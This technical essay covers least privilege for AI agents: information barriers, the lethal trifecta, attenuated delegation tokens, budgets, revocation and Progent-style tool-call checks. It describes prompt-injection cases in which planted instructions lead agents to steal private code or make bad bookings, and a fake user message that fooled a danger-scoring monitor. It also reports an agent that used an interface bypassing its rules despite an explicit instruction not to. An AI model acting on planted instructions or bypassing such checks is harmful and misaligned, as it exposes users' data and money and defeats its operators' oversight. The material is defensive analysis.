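A delegate may have to choose between two permissions that are each acceptable alone but that one person must not hold together. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalises a rule of this kind for financial analysts, who must not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of its competitor. The Stock Exchange's version of the rule had the force of law in Britain at the time. Firms now often call such a rule an "information barrier".

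Brewer and Nash sort a firm's files by client and then group competing clients into "conflict of interest classes". An analyst may open a client's file if she has already opened one of that client's files, or if she has opened none from any client in the same class. Suppose the clients are one bank and two oil companies, A and B. A new analyst can open any file. Once she has opened one of A's files, she can still open the bank's files but not B's. If she had started with B, she couldn't open A's.

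No fixed list of permissions can express this. A list with both oil companies would let her read about both, while a list with only one would take away her choice between them. The system has to record what each person has read. Brewer and Nash illustrate this with a manager who wants an analyst to take over a sick colleague's client. The manager can't tell from the list of clients the analyst is allowed to see whether the change is safe, because the list doesn't show whether the analyst has already opened a competitor's files.

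The record has to follow the person across programs, because if each program had a separate record, she could open A's files in one and B's in another. The same problem arises with software agents if two sub-agents can each read a different company's files and report to the same parent.

Information can also leak through other people's files. Suppose one analyst may read about oil company A and the bank, and another about oil company B and the bank. If the first copies A's plans into the bank's file, the second can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid anyone to write to one client's files while able to read another client's confidential files. This rule is very restrictive. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objects that a user can get write access to only one object, and only early on. An analyst with two clients, for example, could read both sets of files but write in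 neither. Brewer and Nash make one exception, for "sanitised" information. Anyone may read it because it no longer identifies the client, though they assume that effective sanitising is possible.

The policy also means that a firm with five competing car makers as clients needs at least five analysts, and possibly more if the analysts' other clients create conflicts of interest.

### Private data, untrusted input and a way out

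*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a dangerous combination in language-model agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction where the agent will read it, and the agent may then fetch the data and send it to the attacker. This theft can't happen if any one of the three is missing.

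Ordinary products often need all three properties. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an email assistant that reads new messages from various senders, looks through the existing inbox and sends replies. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) summarises Meta's proposal that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within a session. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing something as well as communicating externally, so deleting Ana's files counts even if nothing leaks.

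Conffab reproduces a diagram that labels any pair of properties "Safe", which is too strong. An agent that can read hotel websites and make bookings, but has no private data, might still book a bad hotel because a page contained an instruction to do so. The rule defends well against data theft by prompt injection but only partially against other harm.

Ana's errand breaks the rule because the assistant reads her calendar, visits hotel websites and pays for a room. She could split it into two sessions. The first reads the calendar and returns only two dates, and a simple program checks that they are dates. The second receives the dates, reads the websites and makes the booking without access to the calendar. If her card counts as a sensitive system, which is reasonable, the second session still has all three properties. Ana could then confirm the payment herself. If she didn't, a token for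 one hotel booking of at most €600 would limit the damage, but the session would still break the rule.

### Why a property outlasts the permission

An agent can keep what it has read after losing access to the source. If a check covered only current permissions, the agent could read private files, give up access to them and then open a channel to the outside, without ever holding all three permissions at once.

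*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* simulates such a case as an illustration, not as an experimental result. As in the reported GitHub attack, a coding assistant finds an instruction, planted in a public repository, to collect and publish the user's private code. The assistant asks to read one private repository after another and eventually gets access to eight. Partway through, it also asks to open a pull request (a proposed change that anyone can see) on the public repository. The system refuses because the session already combines untrusted input with private data.

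Later the system withdraws all eight permissions. About fifteen minutes after that, the assistant asks again to open a pull request. It no longer has access to any private repository, so a check of only its current permissions would find untrusted input and an outward channel but no private data, and would approve the request. The system refuses because it still counts the session as having held private data.

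Discarding the agent's context, memory and caches removes this label. This makes an agent easier to manage than a financial analyst, who can't forget a client's plans on request. But the agent mustn't be able to clear the label by starting a new session itself. In the proposed design, only a separate program can create sessions, and it does so when the owner starts a task. Sub-agents inherit the labels of the session they work for.

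The labels also block some legitimate work. If a user asks the agent to move private code into a public repository, the agent can't publish it once the session has read a public issue. A new session doesn't help if it has to read the same code and issue. Either the owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted program has to produce a cleaned version for a separate session, much as Brewer and Nash's analysts can share sanitised information.

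Labels record what an agent might have learned, but not where that information goes. If the agent passes private code to an unrelated delegate working for someone else, that delegate's session doesn't carry the label. Zhou and Zhang raise a related problem with cached results, which can remain available after the agent loses access to the source.

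## Passing authority on: chains of delegation

Ana's assistant may want to delegate part of the errand to someone else, who may then delegate part of that. Each step raises the questions of whether the delegate is allowed to do this and how anyone can later check that the authority has not grown.

### When a delegate may delegate

The traditional legal rule, often quoted in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare*, is that a delegate may not delegate. Ana chose this assistant for their own judgement rather than that of anyone the assistant might pick. Under the American Law Institute's text, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. The principal can give that authority expressly, but courts have also inferred it from trade custom, from mechanical tasks that need no judgement, or from emergencies that left no time to ask. Similarly, someone who hires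 a travel agency expects its staff to do the work.

If a colleague books the Lyon room at the assistant's request and with Ana's permission, the booking binds Ana as if the assistant had made it. The assistant is responsible to Ana for what the colleague does. But if Ana lets the assistant appoint the colleague as a second assistant to Ana, the colleague is a co-agent, and the assistant is normally responsible only for choosing the colleague carelessly.

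Software often has the opposite default. A plain macaroon, for example, works for anyone who holds it. A program also can't compensate Ana for a subagent's mistakes, so limits on sub-delegation have to be built into the credential or the service that accepts it.

*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999), which describes an experimental design for certificates that give permissions to cryptographic keys, discusses three ways to handle delegation. A certificate could leave delegation uncontrolled, carry a yes-or-no mark for whether the holder may delegate, or carry a number that limits how many times a permission can pass from one holder to the next. The argument for no control was that a holder who may not delegate can still lend out the private key or sign requests for someone else, so a ban might only encourage worse security habits. The designers chose the yes-or-no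 mark, which suits an issuer who wants a direct agreement with everyone who uses a permission. A number permits short chains and forbids long ones, but the issuer has to guess how many steps the work will take, and the number doesn't limit how many delegates each holder appoints.

### What Token Exchange records

In OAuth Token Exchange, the protocol that distinguishes delegation from impersonation, a program usually asks the authorisation server for each new token. The server can narrow the scope at that point, and it can list earlier delegates in nested `act` fields (for "actor"):

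```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "hotel.book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "planning-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` names the booking agent, which is using the token now. The planning agent and the assistant held authority before it. Asor (2026) points out in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* that a service receiving the token must base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor. The earlier names record the delegation history for auditors.

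The token shows who took part, but not what each was allowed to do. If the server mistakenly gave the booking agent a wider scope than the planning agent had, the hotel's service couldn't detect the error. A company that runs one server and trusts it may accept this, since the server can refuse to widen a scope. But the server has to be reachable at every hop, which Niyikiza considers a poor fit for agents that call tools in rapid succession or work across several organisations.

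### Tokens that a holder can narrow

Niyikiza's proposal of June 2026 and Asor's of September 2026 both let a token holder make a narrower token without contacting the server. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire within six months, and neither is a standard. Asor intends the two proposals to converge. Niyikiza reports that formal verification of the rules for comparing limits is in progress.

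In both designs the server issues the first token, and each holder makes and signs the next one. Under Niyikiza's rules, a service that receives the chain checks every later token against its parent:

| What the token carries | What the service checks |
|---|---|
| a signature, and the public key of the new holder | the holder of the parent token signed this one |
| its depth, and a maximum depth | the depth is one more than the parent's, and nobody has raised the maximum |
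| times of issue and expiry | the token expires no later than its parent |
| permitted tools, with limits on their arguments | they are a subset of the parent's |
| a hash of the parent token | the token belongs to this parent and no other |

The last holder must also sign each request, including the tool and its arguments, with the private key that matches the last token. Someone who copies the chain from a log or a model's context can't use it without that key.

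The hash matters when one delegate holds several similar grants. Suppose the assistant has one token for the Lyon trip and another for a trip to Marseille, both for hotels up to €600, and makes a narrower token from the Lyon one. Without the hash, someone could present the narrower token as a child of the Marseille token. The amounts would still fit, but the records would show the wrong trip, and withdrawing the Lyon grant might not stop the booking.

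The service can make all these checks offline, with only the chain, the signed request and the server's public key. These inputs don't show whether the service has already carried out the same request, so Niyikiza requires a record of used requests for payments and other actions that can't be undone.

### A chain that asks for too much

Suppose the company's server gives the assistant a token for a tool called `book_hotel`, with a maximum depth of 2. The assistant passes a narrower token to a planning agent, which passes one to a booking agent:

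| Token | Holder | Hotel | Amount | Expires | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₀ | assistant | A, B or C | up to €600 | 18:00 | 0 |
| T₁ | planning agent | A or B | up to €600 | 17:00 | 1 |
| T₂ | booking agent | A | up to €650 | 16:00 | 2 |

The planning agent has found that Hotel A's last room costs €640, so it writes €650 into T₂. Nothing stops it from signing this token, because it does so on its own computer. At 15:00 the booking agent sends the booking service all three tokens and a signed request for the €640 room. The service then works down the chain:

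1. The company's server signed T₀, and T₀ hasn't expired.
2. The assistant's key signed T₁. The depth, expiry time and hash are correct, both hotels are among T₀'s three, and the price limit is no higher than T₀'s. T₁ passes.
3. The planning agent's key signed T₂. The depth, expiry time and hash are correct again, and Hotel A is one of T₁'s two. But €650 is more than €600, so the service refuses the request.

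The service would refuse even a €580 booking with these tokens, because one invalid link invalidates the chain. With a macaroon, the added "up to €650" would have had no effect, and the service would have accepted the €580 booking under the earlier limit. If the planning agent had written €600 into T₂, the chain would have been valid, and the service would have refused the €640 request when it compared the request with T₂.

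In Asor, the holder's software computes each new token as the intersection of the parent token's authority and what the delegate asks for. If the parent token allows €600, a request for €650 would produce a token for €600. The service still has to check the new token, since a dishonest holder can use other software.

The two drafts also use the same field name for the maximum depth but count differently. Niyikiza allows a token whose depth equals the maximum, so a maximum of 2 permits three tokens. Asor requires the last token's depth to be below the maximum, so the same number permits only two, and a service following that rule would refuse T₂. Niyikiza warns that too low a maximum pushes holders to share their broader tokens directly. Ellison and colleagues recorded much the same objection to banning delegation.

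### What the checks cost

Checking a delegation chain takes little time compared with running a language model. *AIP* (2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses Biscuit tokens for chains, with each block taking up 340 to 380 bytes. In a test with several agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. For calls to an MCP server over HTTP, it added 0.22 milliseconds compared with no authentication. The paper leaves a comparison with a real OAuth deployment to future work, so these figures don't show whether the protocol is faster or slower than what companies already use.

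The token format matters more as chains grow. *CAPMAS* (2026) simulated chains of up to 25 hops without running a model, assuming 20 milliseconds per network trip. Delay grew roughly in proportion to the number of hops. But when each signed token contained a re-encoded copy of the entire previous token, its size grew by about a third with every hop and approached 2 MB at 25 hops. Niyikiza recommends that services refuse any chain over 256 KiB.

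### Two delegates and one purchase

A subset check compares one token with the token above it, so it can't detect that two tokens draw on the same allowance. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each also allowed to buy one. The two purchasing agents can buy two items between them while each stays within its limit.

The same thing happens with money. If the assistant passes its €600 limit to three agents and each of them passes it to three more, the nine agents at the end can spend €5,400 between them. All nine chains are valid. For a total limit L and delegates with individual limits l₁, …, lₙ, the subset check establishes

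lᵢ ≤ L for every i

whereas Ana wants

total amount spent by all the delegates ≤ L.

A maximum depth doesn't help much because the chains are short. Asor's format doesn't limit the number of children either, and leaves that limit to whoever issues the tokens.

The assistant could divide the allowance in advance and give two agents €300 each. This is safe without a shared record, but neither agent could book a €580 room. A single room can't be divided, so the assistant would have to give one agent the whole allowance and the other nothing before anyone knew which would find a suitable room.

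The alternative is a shared record in which agents reserve part of the allowance before they use it:

1. The record shows one room available. The first agent asks to reserve it.
2. The software checks the remaining quantity and reduces it to zero in one indivisible step, as with a single-use token.
3. The second agent asks, finds nothing left and stops.
4. If the first agent's booking succeeds, the software marks the room as bought. If it definitely fails, the room becomes available again.

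If the booking request times out, the first agent may still have booked a room. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the allowance reserved until the hotel's service reports whether the booking went through, so that nobody gives the allowance to the second agent.

A service can detect a repeated request if each attempt carries the same identifier. An ordinary program retries by sending the same request, but a language-model agent may respond to a timeout by choosing another hotel or splitting the booking in two, and the second hotel's service cannot detect that these are attempts at the same purchase. The reservation therefore has to be attached to the room Ana wanted, and the software around the agent has to enforce it whichever hotel the agent tries next.

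Narrowing can also serve an attacker. Niyikiza notes that a compromised delegate in the middle of a chain can add restrictions that suit the attacker while obeying every rule. A planning agent that has read a planted instruction could, for example, restrict the booking agent to one overpriced hotel. Tomašev and colleagues warn that even without an attacker, small mismatches of intent can spread quickly down a long chain if each agent carries out any request that isn't plainly forbidden.

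### Delegation budgets

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes a budget for several kinds of harm. A gateway outside the model holds the budget and checks every tool call against it. The budget's six ceilings cover delegation depth, cumulative potential damage (the "blast radius"), irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. The organisation sets the ceilings when a session starts, and they can only stay the same or fall as authority passes down the chain.

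For the blast radius, the organisation gives each resource r a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. The delegate at position i in the chain can reach the set

BR(i) = {r in its scope : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − used(i)}

where used(i) is the damage score already consumed. Muruaga proves that BR(i) ⊆ BR(i − 1), so no delegate can reach a resource that its parent couldn't. The argument is short. The scope can't widen, the ceiling can't rise, and each delegate inherits at least the consumption of its parent, so the amount left can't grow.

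Muruaga's suggested default lowers the ceiling to 70% of its previous value at each hop. Suppose it starts at 1.0 and the session has already used 0.14, the illustrative score for one calendar entry:

| Position | Ceiling | Left | Customer record (0.72) | Shared team document (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1.00 | 0.86 | within reach | within reach |
| second | 0.70 | 0.56 | out of reach | within reach |
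| third | 0.49 | 0.35 | out of reach | out of reach |

Without the 70% factor, the theorem would still hold, but the reach could stay the same at every hop. The proof also relies on the organisation scoring resources consistently along the chain. It compares each delegate only with its own parent, so it doesn't by itself limit the combined actions of two delegates with the same parent. To limit those, both delegates would have to draw on one account that is updated atomically before each action, as Muruaga requires.

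A second theorem covers forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential files and then sending mail outside the company. Under this theorem, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that the organisation's list of forbidden combinations covers every such outcome and the gateway decides on requests one at a time. The first condition is hard to meet. Muruaga tested the gateway on InjecAgent, a public set of prompt-injection attacks. With the complete list, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair, 39.9% of them succeeded. Of 510 attacks intended to do direct harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the complete list, because they needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take.

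The budget also lowered the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers try to misdirect them. The share fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when it refused those actions. Muruaga also ran 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hops, and all matched the model's predictions. Nobody has yet checked the proofs by machine. An attacker can still get around the list of combinations by reading in one session and sending in another, because the gateway keeps a separate history for each session.

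### What revocation can stop

Ana may want to end the errand while several delegates are working on it. What she can still prevent depends on how far each operation has gone. Zhou and Zhang distinguish several stages, which look like this for her trip:

| What has happened when Ana withdraws the grant | What the withdrawal does |
|---|---|
| nobody has read her calendar yet | blocks the read |
| an agent has stored her dates | blocks new reads, but doesn't control the stored copy |
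| the agent has sent a booking request | doesn't cancel it, unless the hotel's service cooperates |
| the request has timed out | blocks a retry, but doesn't reveal whether the first attempt succeeded |
| a hotel has received her itinerary | can't recall it |

Making a narrower token doesn't cancel the wider one, so if Ana revokes only the booking agent's token, the planning agent keeps its authority. Revoking the planning agent's token should also stop the booking agent from using the token derived from it. Under Asor's rules, a service checks the revocation status of every token in the chain that has one, and refuses the request if any has been revoked.

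Revocation also takes effect late at a service that works offline. In Asor's draft, the service checks a list of revoked tokens that it may have downloaded some time earlier. If it downloads the list every ten minutes and Ana revokes a token just after a download, the service may accept the token for almost ten more minutes. If the token expires after one minute, the delay can't exceed one minute, however old the list is. Asor therefore recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for tokens at the end of a chain. Niyikiza's draft doesn't define revocation and relies mainly on short lifetimes. An online server can refuse a revoked token immediately, but it must be reachable for every request.

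Ending a grant shouldn't always end a delegate's access. If the booking agent also works for Ben, revoking Ana's grant should leave Ben's in place. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records delegations as a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent path to it remains valid.

A system may need to restrict a delegate even though nobody has revoked its authority. Suppose an attacker takes control of the assistant after it has delegated to the planning agent. The later tokens are still valid, and a service that checks only those tokens will accept them. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) separates the most a delegate may ever do, D, from what it may do at time t, E(t), and requires E(t) ⊆ D. When the assistant is reported as compromised, E(t) shrinks for the agents that depend on it, but not for unrelated branches. If required information about the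 chain is missing or out of date, the system refuses the request by default. The design relies on something else to detect the compromise, and it doesn't assume that completed actions can be undone. The paper supports the design with worked examples rather than measurements.

### How well models choose narrow grants

Revocation and chain checks can't correct a grant that is wider than the subtask needs but still within the parent's own authority. In multi-agent systems, the main agent is often a language model that chooses which tools and files each subagent gets. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) tested twelve models in this role on 41 synthetic scenarios, with the same pool of subagents for each model. It measured the precision of the grants, which is the share of granted permissions that were appropriate to the subtask. Precision never reached 50% for access to workspace files. Several mid-priced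 models managed subagents better than more expensive ones.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training data, because a record of a successful task shows which files a subagent opened but not which ones it needed. The researchers therefore started from "Agent Skills", packages of instructions and files that explain how to do a particular kind of work. From each one they generated a task and a step-by-step procedure listing the tools and files for every step. A teacher model, GLM-5.2, could see the procedure as it carried out the task, and it gave each subagent matching permissions. The same model, this time as a separate judge that could not see the procedure, accepted 2,871 of 4,413 runs. The researchers then trained two Qwen3.5 models on the accepted runs with the procedures removed, so the models had to infer the permissions from the task.

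| Model, on ClawArena-Team | Precision for tools | Precision for files | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters, before training | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| after training | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 48.1% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
| after training | 57.3% | 43.9% | 45.0% |

Training on the same amount of data from two other projects, which taught collaboration or tool use without specifying permissions, lowered file precision for both models. This supports the view that models don't learn to grant narrow permissions simply by practising delegation.

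The judge checked whether each run completed the task, stayed within the permissions granted, made real use of the Skill and looked natural, but not whether a smaller set of permissions would have worked. The permissions in the training data are therefore only as narrow as the generated procedures and the teacher's reading of them.

Precision can also rise because a main agent grants too little. If a subagent needs three files and the main agent grants only one of them, precision is 100%, but the subagent can't do its work. The trained models completed more tasks than before, so they probably didn't gain precision just by withholding necessary permissions. Still, the larger model's file precision was 59.5%, so about two in five of the file permissions it granted were unnecessary.

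## What a narrower grant prevents and what it does not

Two file permissions that a subagent doesn't need do no harm if it never uses them. The case for removing them depends on what could happen if an error, a theft or a planted instruction led to their use.

### The bounding argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Everything the delegate does that could have consequences passes a check.
2. The check refuses whatever the grant doesn't cover.
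3. The grant covers less than the principal's own rights.

Let E be the set of effects the delegate can cause, G the set the grant covers, and R the set the principal's rights cover. The first two premises give E ⊆ G, and the third gives G ⊂ R. If L(X) is the largest loss anyone could cause using only the effects in X, then

L(E) ≤ L(G) ≤ L(R)

because whatever someone can do with the smaller set, they can also do with the larger one.

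Suppose that Ana's limits apply to total spending and that the travel service keeps the record needed to enforce them. An assistant with all her card rights could cost her €5,000. Under the grant for Lyon, the most she can lose is €600, which is 88% less. This limit doesn't depend on why the money is spent, so it is the same for a careless assistant, a thief with the token, and a program that obeyed an instruction on a hotel's web page. If Ana puts the chance of misuse at 2%, her expected loss is at most €12 instead of €100, and the €600 limit holds even if her estimate is badly wrong.

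A smaller grant doesn't always lower the bound on losses. If Ana withholds the right to change her calendar but lets the assistant use her card up to its full limit, her financial exposure is still €5,000. The bound falls only when the grant excludes whatever would cause the largest loss. The €600 bound covers only financial losses, and the harm from a leak of her calendar is hard to express in euros.

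### How much excess there is to remove

Most of the figures on excess permissions come from cloud computing. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on more than 150 organisations, found that over 90% of identities (the accounts of people and programs) used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on more than 500 risk assessments covering Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud platforms, found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. In Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*, the share used was 2%, for 209 million identities.

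Microsoft sold a product for finding and removing unused permissions, and the 2024 figure comes from that product's customers. The 1% also partly reflects how Microsoft counted. More than half of the identities in the 2023 report were "super admins" with every permission on every resource. There were over 40,000 permissions, so a super admin had to use about 400 different ones to reach 1%. More than 60% of identities had used no permissions in the previous 90 days.

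The figure is good evidence that companies often grant everything, but not that they could safely remove the other 99%. An administrator may go years without needing permission to restore a backup, and then need it urgently.

The other common figure concerns GitHub workflows, scripts that run automatically, for example to test code after each change. In 2022, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues studied 447,000 workflows and found that 99.8% were over-privileged, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports. These workflows had write access to the repository when read access would have been enough. At the time, GitHub gave workflows write access by default, so the study largely measured how rarely people change the default. GitHub made read access the default for new repositories in 2023.

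Both figures show that the third premise is often barely true in practice, though neither describes language-model agents. A grant can be only slightly narrower than the principal's own rights and still allow far more than the task requires. People have little reason to notice, because an unused permission does its holder no harm until someone else takes control of the account.

### Checking every call

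To meet the second premise, a system needs a check that an attacker can't get past by persuasion. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a deployment in which a language model scored each tool call for danger and the software halted any call that scored 3 or more out of 10. When the developers added a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs scored below the threshold.

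Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use fixed rules instead. Their program sits between an agent and its tools. As the paper's third version (May 2026) describes it, a policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. In simplified notation, Ana's policy might be:

```
allow  read_calendar  when week = "12-16 October"
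allow  book_hotel     when city = "Lyon" and amount <= 600
forbid book_hotel     when hotel = "C"
```

When the agent calls a tool, Progent:

1. selects the rules for that tool;
2. tests the "forbid" rules and blocks the call if one matches;
3. tests the "allow" rules and lets the call through unchanged if one matches;
4. blocks the call if no rule matches.

After blocking a call, Progent can end the run, ask the user or return an error message. Shi and colleagues mostly use the error message, which gives the reason for the block and repeats the user's task, so an agent that tried to forward Ana's mail can go back to looking for a hotel.

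A language model writes the rules for this check but takes no part in the check itself. It produces the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have altered. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need to change, without seeing the result. If it decides a change may be needed, it then sees the result and proposes a new policy.

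An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the solver tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

by looking for a call that the new policy P′ would allow and the old policy P would not. If there is no such call, the change takes effect immediately. Otherwise it counts as an expansion and needs approval. Suppose the old policy allows bookings up to €600 at Hotels A and B, and the new one allows up to €500 at Hotels A and D. This is an expansion despite the lower ceiling, because a €400 booking at Hotel D was impossible before.

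This comparison applies the subset test that defines attenuation to successive versions of one grant. It answers part of an objection in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which examined an earlier version of Progent and warned that a planted instruction could get the update step to loosen the rules. With the comparison, the rules can't loosen without approval. The paper's other objection still applies, since the guarantee is only as good as the policy, and people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

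An organisation can also set a fixed policy that takes priority over the one for the task. Shi and colleagues state that the two together never allow more than the fixed policy does, but their procedure doesn't guarantee this. If the fixed policy neither allows nor forbids a call, the task's policy decides and may allow it. An organisation that wants an upper limit therefore has to write it as "forbid" rules.

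### What Progent achieved in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, and on a second benchmark, ASB:

| | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first policy only | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, policy with updates | 1.0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, policy with updates | 3.9% |

GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the policies. In the tests with policy updates, the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The rule that authority can't grow without approval therefore contributed nothing to these results, which mainly show how well GPT-4o wrote policies. In an earlier version of the paper, four other models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, did much worse at this. When they updated the policy during a task, attacks succeeded substantially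 more often than when they left it unchanged.

The tests left out two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text steers the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues consider these attacks unrealistic and outside Progent's purpose, because the policy should allow the booking. But they are among the most likely attacks for someone in Ana's position.

Task completion is harder to judge because Shi and colleagues show it in a chart, describing it as maintained with and without attacks. The earlier version of their paper gives figures for AgentDojo's Slack messaging tasks, where the agent completed 61.9% with a fixed initial policy and 90.5% when the policy could change. The fixed policy did worse because the tools needed for some requests couldn't be known in advance.

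Other researchers have since tested Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released program to 629 AgentDojo attack cases, of which 24 (3.8%) succeeded. The agent completed 53.6% of its tasks under attack and 60.8% without an attack. These two rates don't show how many tasks Progent kept the agent from completing, because that requires a comparison with the same agent running without Progent. They are more informative when compared with the results for CaMeL, a stricter system that takes the agent's plan from the user's request and keeps outside text from altering it. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for Progent.

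Muruaga ran Progent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and handwritten policies. No attack succeeded, and the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks while under attack. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports a less favourable result on its own benchmark, where Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but scored 69.2% for useful work. The paper attributes this to a basic limit of lists of allowed calls. All three comparisons come from papers that propose rival systems, whose developers have less reason to tune Progent carefully.

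GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 39.9% may not describe current agents. If a newer model follows fewer planted instructions even without Progent, Progent has fewer attacks left to stop. A more capable model might also be better at finding a harmful call that the rules allow. The bounding argument is meant to hold even if the model is fully compromised. Muruaga tested that case for the gateway with delegation budgets, treating Claude Haiku 4.5 as fully compromised, and recorded no successful data theft in any of AgentDojo's four domains.

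### Routes that no check covers

Security engineers call the first premise *complete mediation*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* interprets it as making an authorization decision at every tool call, rather than issuing a broad credential at the start of the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes complete mediation as the most demanding of its assumptions. The program that issues credentials can measure only the authority it has issued, but an agent may also reach credentials stored inside its tools or get a confused deputy to act for it.

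Even a good checker can't block calls that bypass it. Users can run Progent as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers without changing the agent's code. The proxy can't block calls to tools built into the agent, because it never receives them. Developers can cover those calls by adding Progent to the agent's code, but someone who has only bought the agent can't do that.

Zabolotnii describes an incident in which an open-source agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task environment. The agent used the interface despite an explicit instruction not to, and the software saved the method for later runs. A narrower grant wouldn't have helped, because nothing compared the agent's actions with the grant.

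Ana's company could remove the other routes by running the agent on a machine with no stored credentials and no network connection except through the checking program. The agent could then reach other systems only through that program, but it could still influence people. Suppose it tells Ana that the hotel wants a €3,000 deposit by bank transfer, and she pays. The €600 ceiling doesn't apply because she used her own rights to make the payment. Progent doesn't address attacks that work through what the agent writes to its user. Ana can protect herself by checking such a request with the hotel directly.

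The delegate may also hold credentials from other people, like the agent that Ana shares with Ben and Chloe. If that agent can spend €2,000 for Ben, a thief who takes control of it can spend €2,600 in total. Ana's loss is at most €600, so the argument holds for her but understates what the company could lose. The argument fails for Ana too if another credential can be used to spend her money, such as a login to a travel agency that has her card on file. The remedy is again a separate session for each principal.

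### Permitted acts that add up

Permitted acts can combine into something the principal would have forbidden. The assistant is allowed to read Ana's calendar and fill in a hotel's booking form, so it could copy her calendar into the form's special requests box. The inequality still holds if L counts whole sequences of acts, because any sequence that is possible under the grant is also possible with all of Ana's rights. But nobody can find L(G) by estimating the possible loss from each permission separately and taking the largest.

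The usual reply is to limit combinations, but such limits cover only the combinations someone has thought of. Zabolotnii tested a coding agent under a rule that lets an action proceed only if it passes every required check. A model from another company then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the checks. The rule let through 35 of the 79 cases that contained a planted fault. No check looked for those faults, so making the decision stricter wouldn't have caught them.

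Time limits work less well for access to information, because an agent keeps what it has read after its access expires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a budget that bounds how much extra authority an agent holds and for how long. In its simulated attack, the budget restricted the agent to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, but an agent can copy a repository in seconds. The paper acknowledges that the budget bounds exposure, not harm, so it recommends forbidding irreversible acts or requiring approval for each one. An expiry date makes misuse less likely by leaving less time for it, but it doesn't reduce the damage from a theft that has already happened. Any bound on leaks must therefore also include sources the agent has read but can no longer open.

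### The Drift tokens

A theft in August 2025 shows the harm that a broad grant without an early end date can allow. Salesloft's Drift is a chat program that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts. According to Google's threat researchers, a thief obtained these tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August to export records, then searched the records for passwords and cloud access keys. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

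The thief didn't need to defeat Salesforce's checks. The tokens were valid and the requests were within their scope, so the first two premises of the bounding argument held. The loss was large because the grants covered so much. Narrower grants would have helped to very different degrees:

| Limit on each token | Likely effect on the theft |
|---|---|
| reading only | almost none, because the thief only needed to read |
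| no access to support cases | protects passwords and keys that customers had pasted into them, but not names and contact details |
| use only from approved network addresses | stops a thief who works from elsewhere, but not one who can send requests from Drift's own systems |
| expiry after an hour | makes old copies useless, but barely slows a thief who exports the data within minutes or can renew the token |
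| a daily cap on exported records | reduces the loss, if Salesforce keeps a running count |

Two companies' accounts support parts of this. Okta, which sells login software, reported that someone tried to use its Drift token but failed because Okta accepted connections to its Salesforce account only from approved addresses. Cloudflare, an internet services company, reported that the thief exported its support cases in just over three minutes, too quickly for an hourly expiry to stop it. Cloudflare also found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them.

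Excluding support cases might have removed a feature some customers used, since a chat program can reasonably need to open or look up a case. Limiting access to one case at a time would have kept that feature and made a bulk export much harder. Restricting network addresses would have had almost no downside, because Drift's servers did not need to connect from anywhere else.

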